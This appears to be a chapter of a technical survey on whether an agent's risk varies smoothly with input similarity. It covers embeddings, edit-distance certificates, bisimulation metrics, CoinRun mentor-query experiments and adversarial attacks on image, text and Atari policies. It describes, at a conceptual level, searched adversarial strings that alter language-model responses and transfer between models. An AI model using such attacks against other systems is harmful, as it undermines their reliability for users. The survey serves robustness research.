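A simple measure of distance between two texts is the number of positions at which their tokens differ, but it works only for texts of equal length. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in characters, words or tokens. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant doesn't apply directly to text, but edit distance satisfies all the axioms of a distance. One can therefore define K as the most a score can change per edit.

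Neither count reflects meaning, which embeddings are meant to capture. An embedding model is a network that turns a text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, is used to measure how similar the texts are. But Cao (2025) found in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that these models often miss negation. For the test sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", people rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. Edit distance also puts the negation closer, since inserting "not" takes one word edit and the paraphrase takes three.

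In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the original was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a test for whether an embedding separates harmless edits from meaning-changing ones. For a given text, the test compares the largest squared distance that any listed harmless edit moves the embedding with the smallest squared distance that any listed meaning-changing edit moves it. The embedding separates the two kinds of edit only if the second distance is larger. An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) fails this test. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so the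 harmless edit moved the embedding by 0.08 and the negation moved it by 0.04. A familiarity check based on this distance would accept the negated sentence whenever it accepted the harmless rewording.

### Strings found by automated search

Automated searches have found short, apparently meaningless strings that change a language model's response when added to a prompt. If such a string really has no meaning, the right response stays the same, so the altered prompt is an adversarial example much like the altered photographs. The searches prove that such strings exist but give little information about how common they are.

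With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Even if 10⁶⁰ of them changed the model's response, a random string would have only a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of changing it. If someone had found such a string by trying a million at random, the share of strings that change the response would probably be around one in a million. We can't estimate the share this way when the search is guided by information about the model, because a guided search can find far rarer strings.

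Ordinary text also fills very little of this space. If each token had 20 plausible successors, there would be about 10²⁶ ordinary strings of 20 tokens, or one in every 10⁷⁴ possible strings. People almost never write apparently meaningless strings, so the effects of these strings are weak evidence about how a model behaves on ordinary prompts.

Effective strings are rarer when more of their tokens matter. If the effect requires k particular tokens in particular positions, about one random string in 10⁵ᵏ has them. With k = 1, that is one in 100,000, and the token might well turn up in ordinary text. Randomly editing a string helps estimate k. If the edits change each of the 20 tokens with a probability of 10%, a string whose tokens all matter keeps its effect 12% of the time, compared with 81% if two of them matter. A string that small random edits disable is therefore probably rare, and a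 vote over several randomly edited copies of the prompt would often defeat it.

Studies suggest that some tokens in machine-generated prompts matter much more than others. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a finding that such prompts depend more on token order than prompts written by people do. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined machine-generated prompts for six language models and found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output. Some of their alterations had similar effects on natural language, so part of the explanation may lie in how these models process any text. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated prompts produce different internal activity from human ones even when the outputs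 are similar.

Some adversarial effects transfer between models. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reports results for 100 three-token prompts found by a search on GPT-2. On the larger GPT-3, 4% of them produced the same two-token output as on GPT-2, and 50% produced the same first token. Some of this agreement may come from ordinary word associations, which every language model learns. Any transfer beyond that suggests that the models share the features responsible, as image classifiers often do, but it doesn't make people more likely to type such prompts by accident.

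### Early studies of harmless variation

For an agent that nobody is attacking, unintentional changes to the input are more relevant than adversarial ones. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of prompts, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification tasks, they sampled 10 formats and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Using larger models or adding more solved examples to the prompt did not remove the effect.

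Rewording had similar effects on models of that period. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose accuracy was 9.38% with the worst.

The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy, so a single bad format can make it large. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters as the separator between solved examples in the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the spread was between 18 and 29 points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, so most of them lowered accuracy much less than "?" did. Naming the separator in the prompt raised the accuracy of one of the small models by 14.2 points,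 so some of the errors may have come from misidentifying where one example ended and the next began.

### Averages and individual answers

Part of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompt templates. On one science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when it was scored by a common automatic method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that rigid scoring, not the models, may account for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

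Their own data show that a stable average can hide unstable answers. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The average stayed steady because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. *POSIX* (2024) adds that accuracy also doesn't measure switches from one wrong answer to another. An agent's safety depends on individual actions, so the 27% of questions with mixed results matter more for safety than the half-point deviation in the average.

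*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain, produced no statistically reliable shift in how four models chose overall. This doesn't show that individual choices were stable, because they could have changed in both directions and left the average about the same.

### Typing errors and paraphrases in newer models

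Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested commercial and open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the questions in four ways:

- Word-level changes include typing errors, extra spaces, split words and the deletion of very common words.
- Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.
- Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.
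- Paraphrases reword the question.

People and a language model checked the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer them. The table gives the average accuracy lost across the benchmarks, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
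| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The two commercial models date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest available. Padding reduced their accuracy much less than the small Llama model's, but word-level changes reduced it nearly as much as they did Llama's. A 6.49-point loss means at least 65 in 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong. The losses from paraphrasing may be small partly because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read.

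Written reasoning helped only slightly. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, its average loss under three of the most harmful word-level changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The other *Brittlebench* prompts asked for only a single letter as the answer, but typing errors also hurt longer answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors based on real keyboard layouts and found the largest losses on tasks that require reasoning or free writing.

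These results are better evidence against local generalization, in the 2013 sense, than the strings found by search. The alterations resemble what users type and change several percent of answers, whereas small random noise hardly ever changes an image classifier's answer. The results don't show that most texts are close to an error, because exam questions are often hard for the model, and a slight change can be enough to alter its answer when it is nearly undecided.

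### The order of options

Tests of option order support this explanation. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) first had a model rate each option alone, so order could have no effect, and then presented all the options together in different orders. Changing the order mostly changed which of the few highest-rated options the model chose. This is what one would expect from the margin, since a small disturbance can reverse the ranking of two options whose scores are close.

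Models differ a lot in how often reordering the options changes their answers. *Maya a1* (2026) reports a test in which models that choose from a list answered 270 questions, each with 12 options presented in 24 random orders. The order changed the least stable model's answers on 35.2% of the questions and the most stable model's on 10.7%. The designers of the most stable model had shuffled the options during training, which removed any detectable preference for particular positions but didn't prevent all of the changes. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) finds that sensitivity to order grows with the number of options and over a series of decisions. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models, finds that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee less sensitivity.

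When a model rates two options almost equally, switching between them does little harm as long as they are also about equally safe. Close scores don't guarantee this, because the model may give a safe action and a dangerous one nearly the same score.

Language models can also react too little to a change in wording. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites experiments in which models performed well even when their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. Like the network that missed the redrawn digits, these models stayed stable when the meaning of the input changed.

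### Certificates based on deleting words

Randomized smoothing can also certify text classifiers, using random deletion instead of random noise. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to texts with more than two possible labels. The classifier labels many copies of a text, with each word in each copy deleted independently with probability p, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

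Suppose someone replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the deletion removes all r of them, and the original and the altered text then leave exactly the same words behind. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by a margin m, it stays ahead as long as 2(1 − pʳ) is less than m. The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this condition, or

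r = ⌊logₚ(1 − m/2)⌋

apart from exact ties. Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Deletion is enough for this because it can reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text.

A large radius requires deleting nearly all of the text. With p = 0.9, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 6 edits, and with p = 0.8 only 3. The table's results are for a fairly small language model that Huang and colleagues trained further on texts with missing words.

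| Task | Average length in words | Words deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with deletion | Median certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

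An average spam message keeps about 23 of its 228 words, which is evidently enough to recognize it. Accuracy falls more on film reviews, where Huang and colleagues suggest that single words such as "not" matter more. The method works best when many words indicate the same answer. An instruction such as "do not delete the file" depends on the single word "not", which would be missing from nine copies out of ten at p = 0.9.

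A related method masks words instead of deleting them. This keeps the length of the text fixed, so the certificate covers only substitutions and no longer holds if even one word is inserted. In tests on news topic classification, *MaskPure* (2024) reports that the older method RanMASK had a median certified radius of one word when it masked 40% of the words, and five words when it masked 90%.

Later work improved on fixed deletion rates. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of words from longer texts, which raised the average certified radius by more than 50%. They also report that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each additional word of radius multiplies the number of texts by a few million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to four or five more words. The 2024 certificate is still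 used, for example in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) limits how much a network's scores can change per character edit, which removes the need for voting. A single run gives a certificate with no chance of error, but the method covers only convolutional classifiers.

### What a radius in edits covers

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied masking to GPT-3.5, a much larger language model. The masking method, RanMASK, certified predictions against an average of 1.24 word substitutions for short film reviews, 2.78 for news topics and 0.80 for mathematical word problems. The paper's own method gave somewhat higher averages, but these depend on an assumed factor for how well the meaning survives when other words fill the gaps. Both methods' certificates apply to a shortened text from which a language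 model has already removed the less informative words, so they don't directly cover edits to the original.

Suppose a math problem says that a farmer has 12 cows and buys 5 more, and a language model correctly answers that he now has 17. A certificate that the answer is stable under any one-word substitution proves that the model would still answer 17 if someone changed the 5 to a 6, when the correct answer would be 18. A larger certified radius allows more words to be substituted and so guarantees more such mistakes.

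Paraphrases are usually outside the certified radius. Paraphrasing the seven-word polar bear sentence takes three edits. At that rate, rewording a 228-word spam message would take about 98 edits, while the median certificate covers 6. The texts inside the radius are mostly ungrammatical, because nearly all of the millions of single-word substitutions produce nonsense. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

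## Which measure of similarity the assumption should use

Edit distance and embeddings are both unreliable measures of whether texts mean the same thing, and any other measure of similarity can be wrong about which situations are equally safe. Local generalization of risk assumes a limit on how fast safety can fall with distance, so whether it holds depends on the definition of distance. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they have the same density and location. But if the risk jumped for every spot over 3 mm, the assumption might fail for an encoding that represents size as a single number.

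### Repairing the assumption with another encoding

Suppose ordering a biopsy always has a payoff of 0.999, while waiting has a payoff of 0.999 for spots of up to 3 mm and 0.9 for larger ones. The mentor waits up to 3 mm and orders a biopsy above that. If the agent applies the mentor's advice for a 2.99 mm spot to a 3.01 mm spot, it loses 0.099 over a distance of 0.02, so L must be at least 4.95. As the two sizes approach 3 mm from either side, the required L grows without limit.

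If we add a second coordinate that is 0 for spots of up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones, any two spots on opposite sides of the threshold are at least 1 apart, and L = 0.099 is enough.

The new coordinate works because it puts a gap between situations where the mentor acts differently. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) prove in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* that a continuous policy that picks from a finite list of actions must pick the same one everywhere if the space of situations is connected. A mentor who uses more than one action therefore has to switch abruptly somewhere. The assumption can still hold if both actions are about equally safe at the switch, or if the encoding leaves a gap between the situations on either side. But whoever adds the coordinate must already know that 3 mm matters, which is the kind of thing the mentor was supposed to teach.

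Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable encoding may be hard to construct, but they reply that the agent doesn't need to have one. They require only that some encoding satisfies the assumption, and that the agent can compute the distance under that encoding from the current situation to the nearest relevant one in its record. They suggest that an out-of-distribution detector's score could serve as this distance.

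Both parts of this reply must refer to the same encoding. Suppose the assumption holds in the encoding with two coordinates, but the agent compares only sizes, with a threshold of ε = 0.1. If its record contains advice to wait when a spot measures 2.95 mm, it treats a 3.04 mm spot as familiar. When its default learner proposes waiting, the agent waits and loses 0.099, ten times the guaranteed limit of Lε.

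### Two extreme measures

An encoding can easily satisfy the assumption without being useful. Suppose any two distinct situations are at distance 1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality holds with L = 1 for every mentor and every environment, including those in which no agent that rarely asks can avoid catastrophe. But with any threshold below 1, only an exact repeat counts as familiar. Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same situation twice, so it would ask at every step.

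At the other extreme, suppose all situations are at distance 0. Once the mentor has demonstrated an action, the familiarity check allows that action everywhere and triggers no more queries about it. Only the default learner's random queries continue. The inequality then requires every action the mentor uses to be equally safe in every situation. A driver who sometimes brakes and sometimes drives on would violate it unless the two actions were always interchangeable.

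Le Lan and colleagues call these the identity metric and the trivial metric. Every bounded function is Lipschitz under the identity metric, while only constant functions are Lipschitz under the trivial metric. A useful measure has to lie between them, grouping enough situations to save queries while separating those where advice given for one would be dangerous in another.

One such measure would be the loss itself. The distance between x and x′ would be the larger of the two losses from using the mentor's advice for one situation in the other. The inequality would then hold with L = 1, and two situations would be far apart only if confusing them did harm. But the agent never observes payoffs, so it can't compute this measure.

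### The cost of dimension

Separating more situations from one another takes more dimensions. Three points can all be 1 apart in a plane, and four can in three-dimensional space, but a million such points need 999,999 dimensions. The agent also has to make more queries when there are more dimensions, because it needs recorded advice near every situation it meets. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a region grows like ε^(−n) as ε shrinks, where n is the number of dimensions.

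This drawback appears in the guarantee as the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), which bounds the agent's total regret up to constants and a logarithm. The default learner also asks at random on this share of steps, however familiar the situations are.

| Dimensions (n) | Factor for T = one million steps | Increase in T needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.53 | 4.2 million times |
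| 100 | 0.93 | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

With 100 dimensions, the agent would still ask at random on 93% of a million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve with T when n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples in advance, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is 0.998. Real situations may vary in far fewer directions than their encoding has coordinates, and a covering argument could use that. But even 40 directions, roughly the estimate for ImageNet that Bubeck and Sellke cite, would give a factor of 0.84. These are worst-case limits, so an agent might do better in practice, but they show why adding coordinates until the assumption holds has a drawback.

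### Pixel and perceptual distances

The table compares four measures that designers might use when the agent observes images.

| Measure | Does risk vary smoothly in it? | Can the agent compute it? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | Not reliably, since a few pixels can change which action is safe | Yes, exactly | Harmless shifts count as large and critical details as small |
| Perceptual distance | Only where risk depends on overall appearance | Yes, with a trained network | Small but critical details hardly count |
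| Features of the agent's own network | Only for differences that mattered in training | Yes | Different situations get nearly the same features |
| Bisimulation metric | Yes, for each fixed action | Only with a full model of the environment | Learned versions can shrink towards the trivial metric |

In the earlier driving examples, changing the colour of a distant traffic light had a Euclidean norm of 1, while shifting a photograph by one pixel had a norm of about 19. If the threshold is high enough for the shifted photograph to count as familiar, the image with the changed light counts as familiar too. If the threshold is below 1, neither counts as familiar, but almost no new frame does either, so in practice the pixel norm becomes much like the identity metric.

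Distances in physical space have a similar weakness. A car that passes within inches of another does no damage, but a slightly different path would have caused a crash. Plaut notes that smoothness assumptions work poorly for such close calls, where two situations are similar but only one is irreparable.

Small pixel changes can also sway a human mentor. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, they changed how people labelled about a tenth of the attacked images. If a person supervises a car through its camera, such a change could alter the person's advice while the road stays the same. A person who always switched from "brake" to "drive on" at one exact point between the original image and the altered one would violate the assumption for every L, just as an unstable network does. More plausibly, people hesitate near such a point and answer inconsistently, so their average advice changes gradually.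 A finite L might then satisfy an averaged version of the assumption, like the one for a network mentor with noisy input.

Those images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, so the study is evidence that small changes in pixel distance can sometimes alter human judgment, but not that ordinary adversarial examples often mislead people.

Perceptual distances are meant to measure how different two images look. LPIPS, for example, compares the features that a trained image network computes for each image, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. But perceptual distances don't measure risk. Two street scenes that differ only in the colour of a distant light look almost the same, so a distance that matches people's judgments of appearance will be small. A distance like LPIPS also depends on a network, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

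### Different situations with nearly the same features

A familiarity check could instead compare the features that the agent's own network has learned. These features are usually fewer than the pixels, which lowers n, and training tends to make them insensitive to differences that don't affect the task. They can also become insensitive to differences that matter, which is called excessive invariance. The stable network that missed Tramèr and colleagues' redrawn digits had this fault, as do the text embeddings that place a sentence close to its negation.

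Ilyas and colleagues created pairs of this kind when they filtered images through an ordinary network. Each filtered image nearly matched an unrelated image in the network's last hidden layer but still mostly looked like the picture it was made from. A familiarity check based on that layer would rate two visibly different pictures as almost identical. Such pairs are harder to create with an adversarially trained network, because matching another image's features in that network requires visibly changing the picture.

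Such failures can also occur without a deliberate search for them. Suppose red and green lights never affected the reward during training because the training roads had no cross traffic. Training would have done little to make the network represent the colour, so two frames that differ only in the light could have features 0.01 apart. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent would apply the advice for a green light at a red one. Making the network more stable wouldn't help, because its features already change too little.

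Lowering the threshold doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If harmless changes of lighting move the features by 0.03, a threshold below 0.01 separates the two lights but also makes the agent ask whenever a passing cloud changes the lighting. As with text embeddings, a threshold works only if harmless changes move the features less than dangerous ones do.

### Comparing rewards and future transitions

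Bisimulation metrics define similarity by consequences instead of appearance. Two situations are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar situations afterwards. The standard definition is

d(x, x′) = max over actions y of [ |r(x, y) − r(x′, y)| + γW(P(x, y), P(x′, y)) ].

r(x, y) is the reward for action y in situation x, P(x, y) is the probability distribution of the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It uses d itself to measure that distance, so the definition is circular, but applying the formula repeatedly from d = 0 leads to a consistent solution.

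For example, if two camera frames differ only in invisible pixel changes that affect neither rewards nor later events, the distance between them is 0. If continuing to drive has a payoff of 0.999 in one frame and 0.4 in the other, the distance is at least 0.599, however few pixels differ.

When the payoff μ is the reward, this metric makes half of the assumption true by definition. For any fixed action, the payoffs in two situations differ by at most the distance between the situations, so each action's payoff is Lipschitz with constant 1. If the mentor always picks the safest action, the earlier argument for smooth payoffs shows that local generalization of risk holds with L = 2.

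The assumption also depends on the mentor, and the metric can't make up for a bad one. Suppose the mentor is a network that switches its advice from "brake" to "drive on" because of the invisible pattern. The frames with and without the pattern are at distance 0, but the advice differs in safety by 0.599, so no value of L satisfies the inequality.

Bisimulation metrics are also hard to compute. With a full model of the environment, the amount of computation grows with at least the fifth power of the number of states. An agent with such a model would already know the risks of each action and would hardly need a mentor.

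Le Lan and colleagues also found the standard bisimulation metric too strict, because it separates two states whenever any sequence of actions can distinguish them. They built 100 random environments with 200 states each, then estimated the value of each action in an unfamiliar state from the nearest known state. The bisimulation metric did worse than a simpler one that compares only the value of each action under the best policy.

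They also tested lax bisimulation, which may match an action in one state with a different action in another. It was the best of their metrics for transferring the overall value of a state, but it failed at transferring the values of individual actions. That makes it a poor choice for Plaut and colleagues' agent, which borrows actions. For example, two mirror-image roads could be at distance 0, even though steering left on one corresponds to steering right on the other.

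### Why learned versions can collapse

Researchers usually approximate a simpler version of the metric, which compares only the rewards and transitions under one policy. If that policy is the mentor's, the metric compares how safe the mentor is in each situation, not what happens when the agent applies advice from one situation to the other. For example, braking for a pedestrian and driving along an empty road can both have a payoff of 0.999, but continuing to drive when a pedestrian is in front of the car has a payoff of 0.4.

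*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a bound that makes the problem precise. The distance between any two states is at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the largest difference in reward, where c_R and c_T are the weights on rewards and transitions. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, a mentor whose payoff always lies between 0.999 and 1 gives distances of at most 0.01. This version of the metric therefore gets closer to the trivial one as the mentor gets safer, and if the mentor is perfectly safe, every reward is 1 and every distance is 0.

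Similar failures occur when a network learns the metric. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) showed that sparse or nearly constant rewards can make the learned representation collapse, because the network represents most sequences of events similarly. Representations can also grow uncontrollably if their size isn't limited. The paper proposed limiting their size, rewarding the agent for reaching states it predicts badly, and training the network to infer which action led from one state to the next.

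Liang and colleagues prevent the collapse by replacing observed rewards with random samples from a learned reward predictor whose variance can't fall below a minimum. They prove that the average size of the space then stays above zero even when all true rewards are zero. But this separation comes from the predictor's noise, so it needn't be greater between situations that differ in risk.

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual metric also fails to represent some distinctive cases because of how it defines the gap between rewards. Their revision adds a measure for state-action pairs. This seems closer to what the agent needs, since it has to judge a particular action in a particular situation.

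The practical benefit of learning such metrics is uncertain. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five methods on 20 tasks with compact state descriptions and 14 with images, adding various kinds of distracting noise. In theory, the exact bisimulation metric ignores such noise, but training a representation to match a metric added only marginal benefit when they isolated its effect from the rest of each method. One method's success on the compact tasks came largely from learning to predict its own future representations and from normalizing them.

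### Detectors as familiarity checks

If no explicit metric is suitable, a detector trained to recognize unfamiliar inputs might approximate one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end during training and in a random place afterwards. They trained one agent on the original levels and an expert on the changed ones. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 changed levels, where it could request individual actions from the expert. Reaching the coin scored 10 points, and every other outcome scored 0.

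They compared three kinds of rule at equal rates of asking:

- Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its action, for example by asking when its preferred action had a low probability.
- Two rules used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats inputs that fall far outside it as unfamiliar. One version received the raw image and the other received features from the agent's network.
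- The last rule asked at random, with the same probability at every step.

Every rule did better than never asking. Deep SVDD beat the uncertainty rules when it used the agent's features, but it barely beat them when it used raw images. Asking at random clearly beat all the uncertainty rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

The uncertainty rules usually triggered a question at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues had set the thresholds on the original levels, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would trigger a question on 20% of steps there. On the changed levels, the rules triggered questions on nearly the same share of steps. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed the agent's overall uncertainty, even though it changed which way the agent should go.

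To find out whether any rule could do better, Trinh and colleagues trained two more directly on the changed levels, with access to the rewards. Both far outperformed all the others. The rule that received raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay, regardless of the coin itself.

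Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. During training, the agent could succeed by running to the right, without locating the coin. Distances between those features therefore can't show that the coin has moved. Moving the coin does change the raw image, but only by a few pixels among the many that change with the scenery. CoinRun thus shows the weaknesses of both pixel distances and learned features without involving an attacker.

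In the later CoinRun experiments that Plaut describes, asking at random at every step was again among the best rules. This rule doesn't measure similarity, but the longer an agent runs without finishing, the more likely it is to have asked. Because the rule relies on the wrong goal being harmless, Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches that goal.

These experiments do not directly test Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. Deep SVDD scores how far an input lies from one central point, while the algorithm needs the distance to the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. The agents also kept no record of the expert's answers. Such a record would let an agent detect that the expert had never recommended an action in similar levels, but the agent would still need a distance measure that depends on the coin's position. Plaut considers it an open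 question whether standard detectors compute distances in a suitable metric.

Even a good detector needs a threshold. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can yield control to an expert, takes candidate thresholds from the confidence scores of 64 training runs and keeps the one that performs best in validation. Designers can choose a threshold this way if they can observe failures in a game or simulator. An agent that never observes payoffs and must avoid catastrophe from its first step can't tune its threshold by making mistakes.

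## Agents in natural environments

Moving the coin in CoinRun misled an agent even though nobody had searched for an input that would fool it. Most agents likewise receive inputs that nobody chose to fool them. These inputs come from their surroundings and the results of their earlier actions, so a network's least stable points matter only if ordinary events lead the agent to them. Random noise seldom reaches those points when the stable radius is several times the noise level, as the earlier calculation of crossings showed. But people also move cameras, change the lighting and let documents go out of date, and these changes are larger and more structured than noise.

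### Early attacks on game-playing policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked networks that play four Atari video games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each network receives the last four frames, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and chooses an action. They altered these frames with the fast gradient sign method. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. In one Pong example, the network chose a good action for the original frame but missed the ball after the change.

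A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so rounding the frame to 8-bit precision removes it. The attacker therefore has to change the numbers inside the system, after the camera or game has produced the image. The attacker also knew the network's weights or, in a weaker version, could train a similar policy in the same game and design the attack against that one. The weaker attacks did less damage but still lowered scores significantly in most games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, also from 2017, reported that small changes of this kind could switch the action a policy chose.

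These experiments showed that policies share the instability of image classifiers, but they did not measure how often a policy would encounter an adversarial frame in ordinary play.

### Corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of how image classifiers perform without an attacker. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each type, the sum of a network's error rates over the five levels is divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all types, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

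ResNet-50 scored 76.7. But it also made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, 23.9% compared with 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet networks.

Scores have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for a large network trained on images without labels, and errors between 22.7 and 40.0 for eight competing networks. These tests used larger images and a different procedure, so the exact difference from 76.7 means little. A score of zero should not be expected, because the harshest corruption often hides the object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out that level for this reason.

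A system built on a robust general-purpose network isn't necessarily robust. *MoPET* (2026) reports that classifiers built on DINOv3 lost 4.5 to 29.9 percentage points on corrupted medical images, depending on how the researchers had adapted the network to the task.

How bad a corrupted image looks is also a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 133 corruptions to the images in multiple-choice questions and tested nine open models that read both images and text. On the more visual of two question sets, between 64% and 90% of the mild corruptions lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening, and the worst corruptions, such as resampling and elastic stretching, lowered it by up to 34 points.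 Testing only a few corruptions could easily miss the harmful ones.

### Shifted frames in Atari games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared an attack on Atari policies with simple changes that require no knowledge of the policy. The attack searches for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action. The simple changes include blurring the frame, rotating it by a few degrees and shifting it by one or two pixels. In the table, a loss of 100% means the policy's score fell from its normal level to the lowest possible.

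| Game | Shift in pixels (horizontal, vertical) | Loss from the attack | Loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1, 1 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| JamesBond | 0, 1 | 45.1% | 86.5% |
| Pong | 2, 1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Riverraid | 1, 2 | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| TimePilot | 2, 2 | 56.7% | 62.3% |

In all five games, the shift also changed the picture less than the attack did, as measured by LPIPS, a perceptual distance. So inputs that cause failure are not confined to a few directions that only an optimizer could find.

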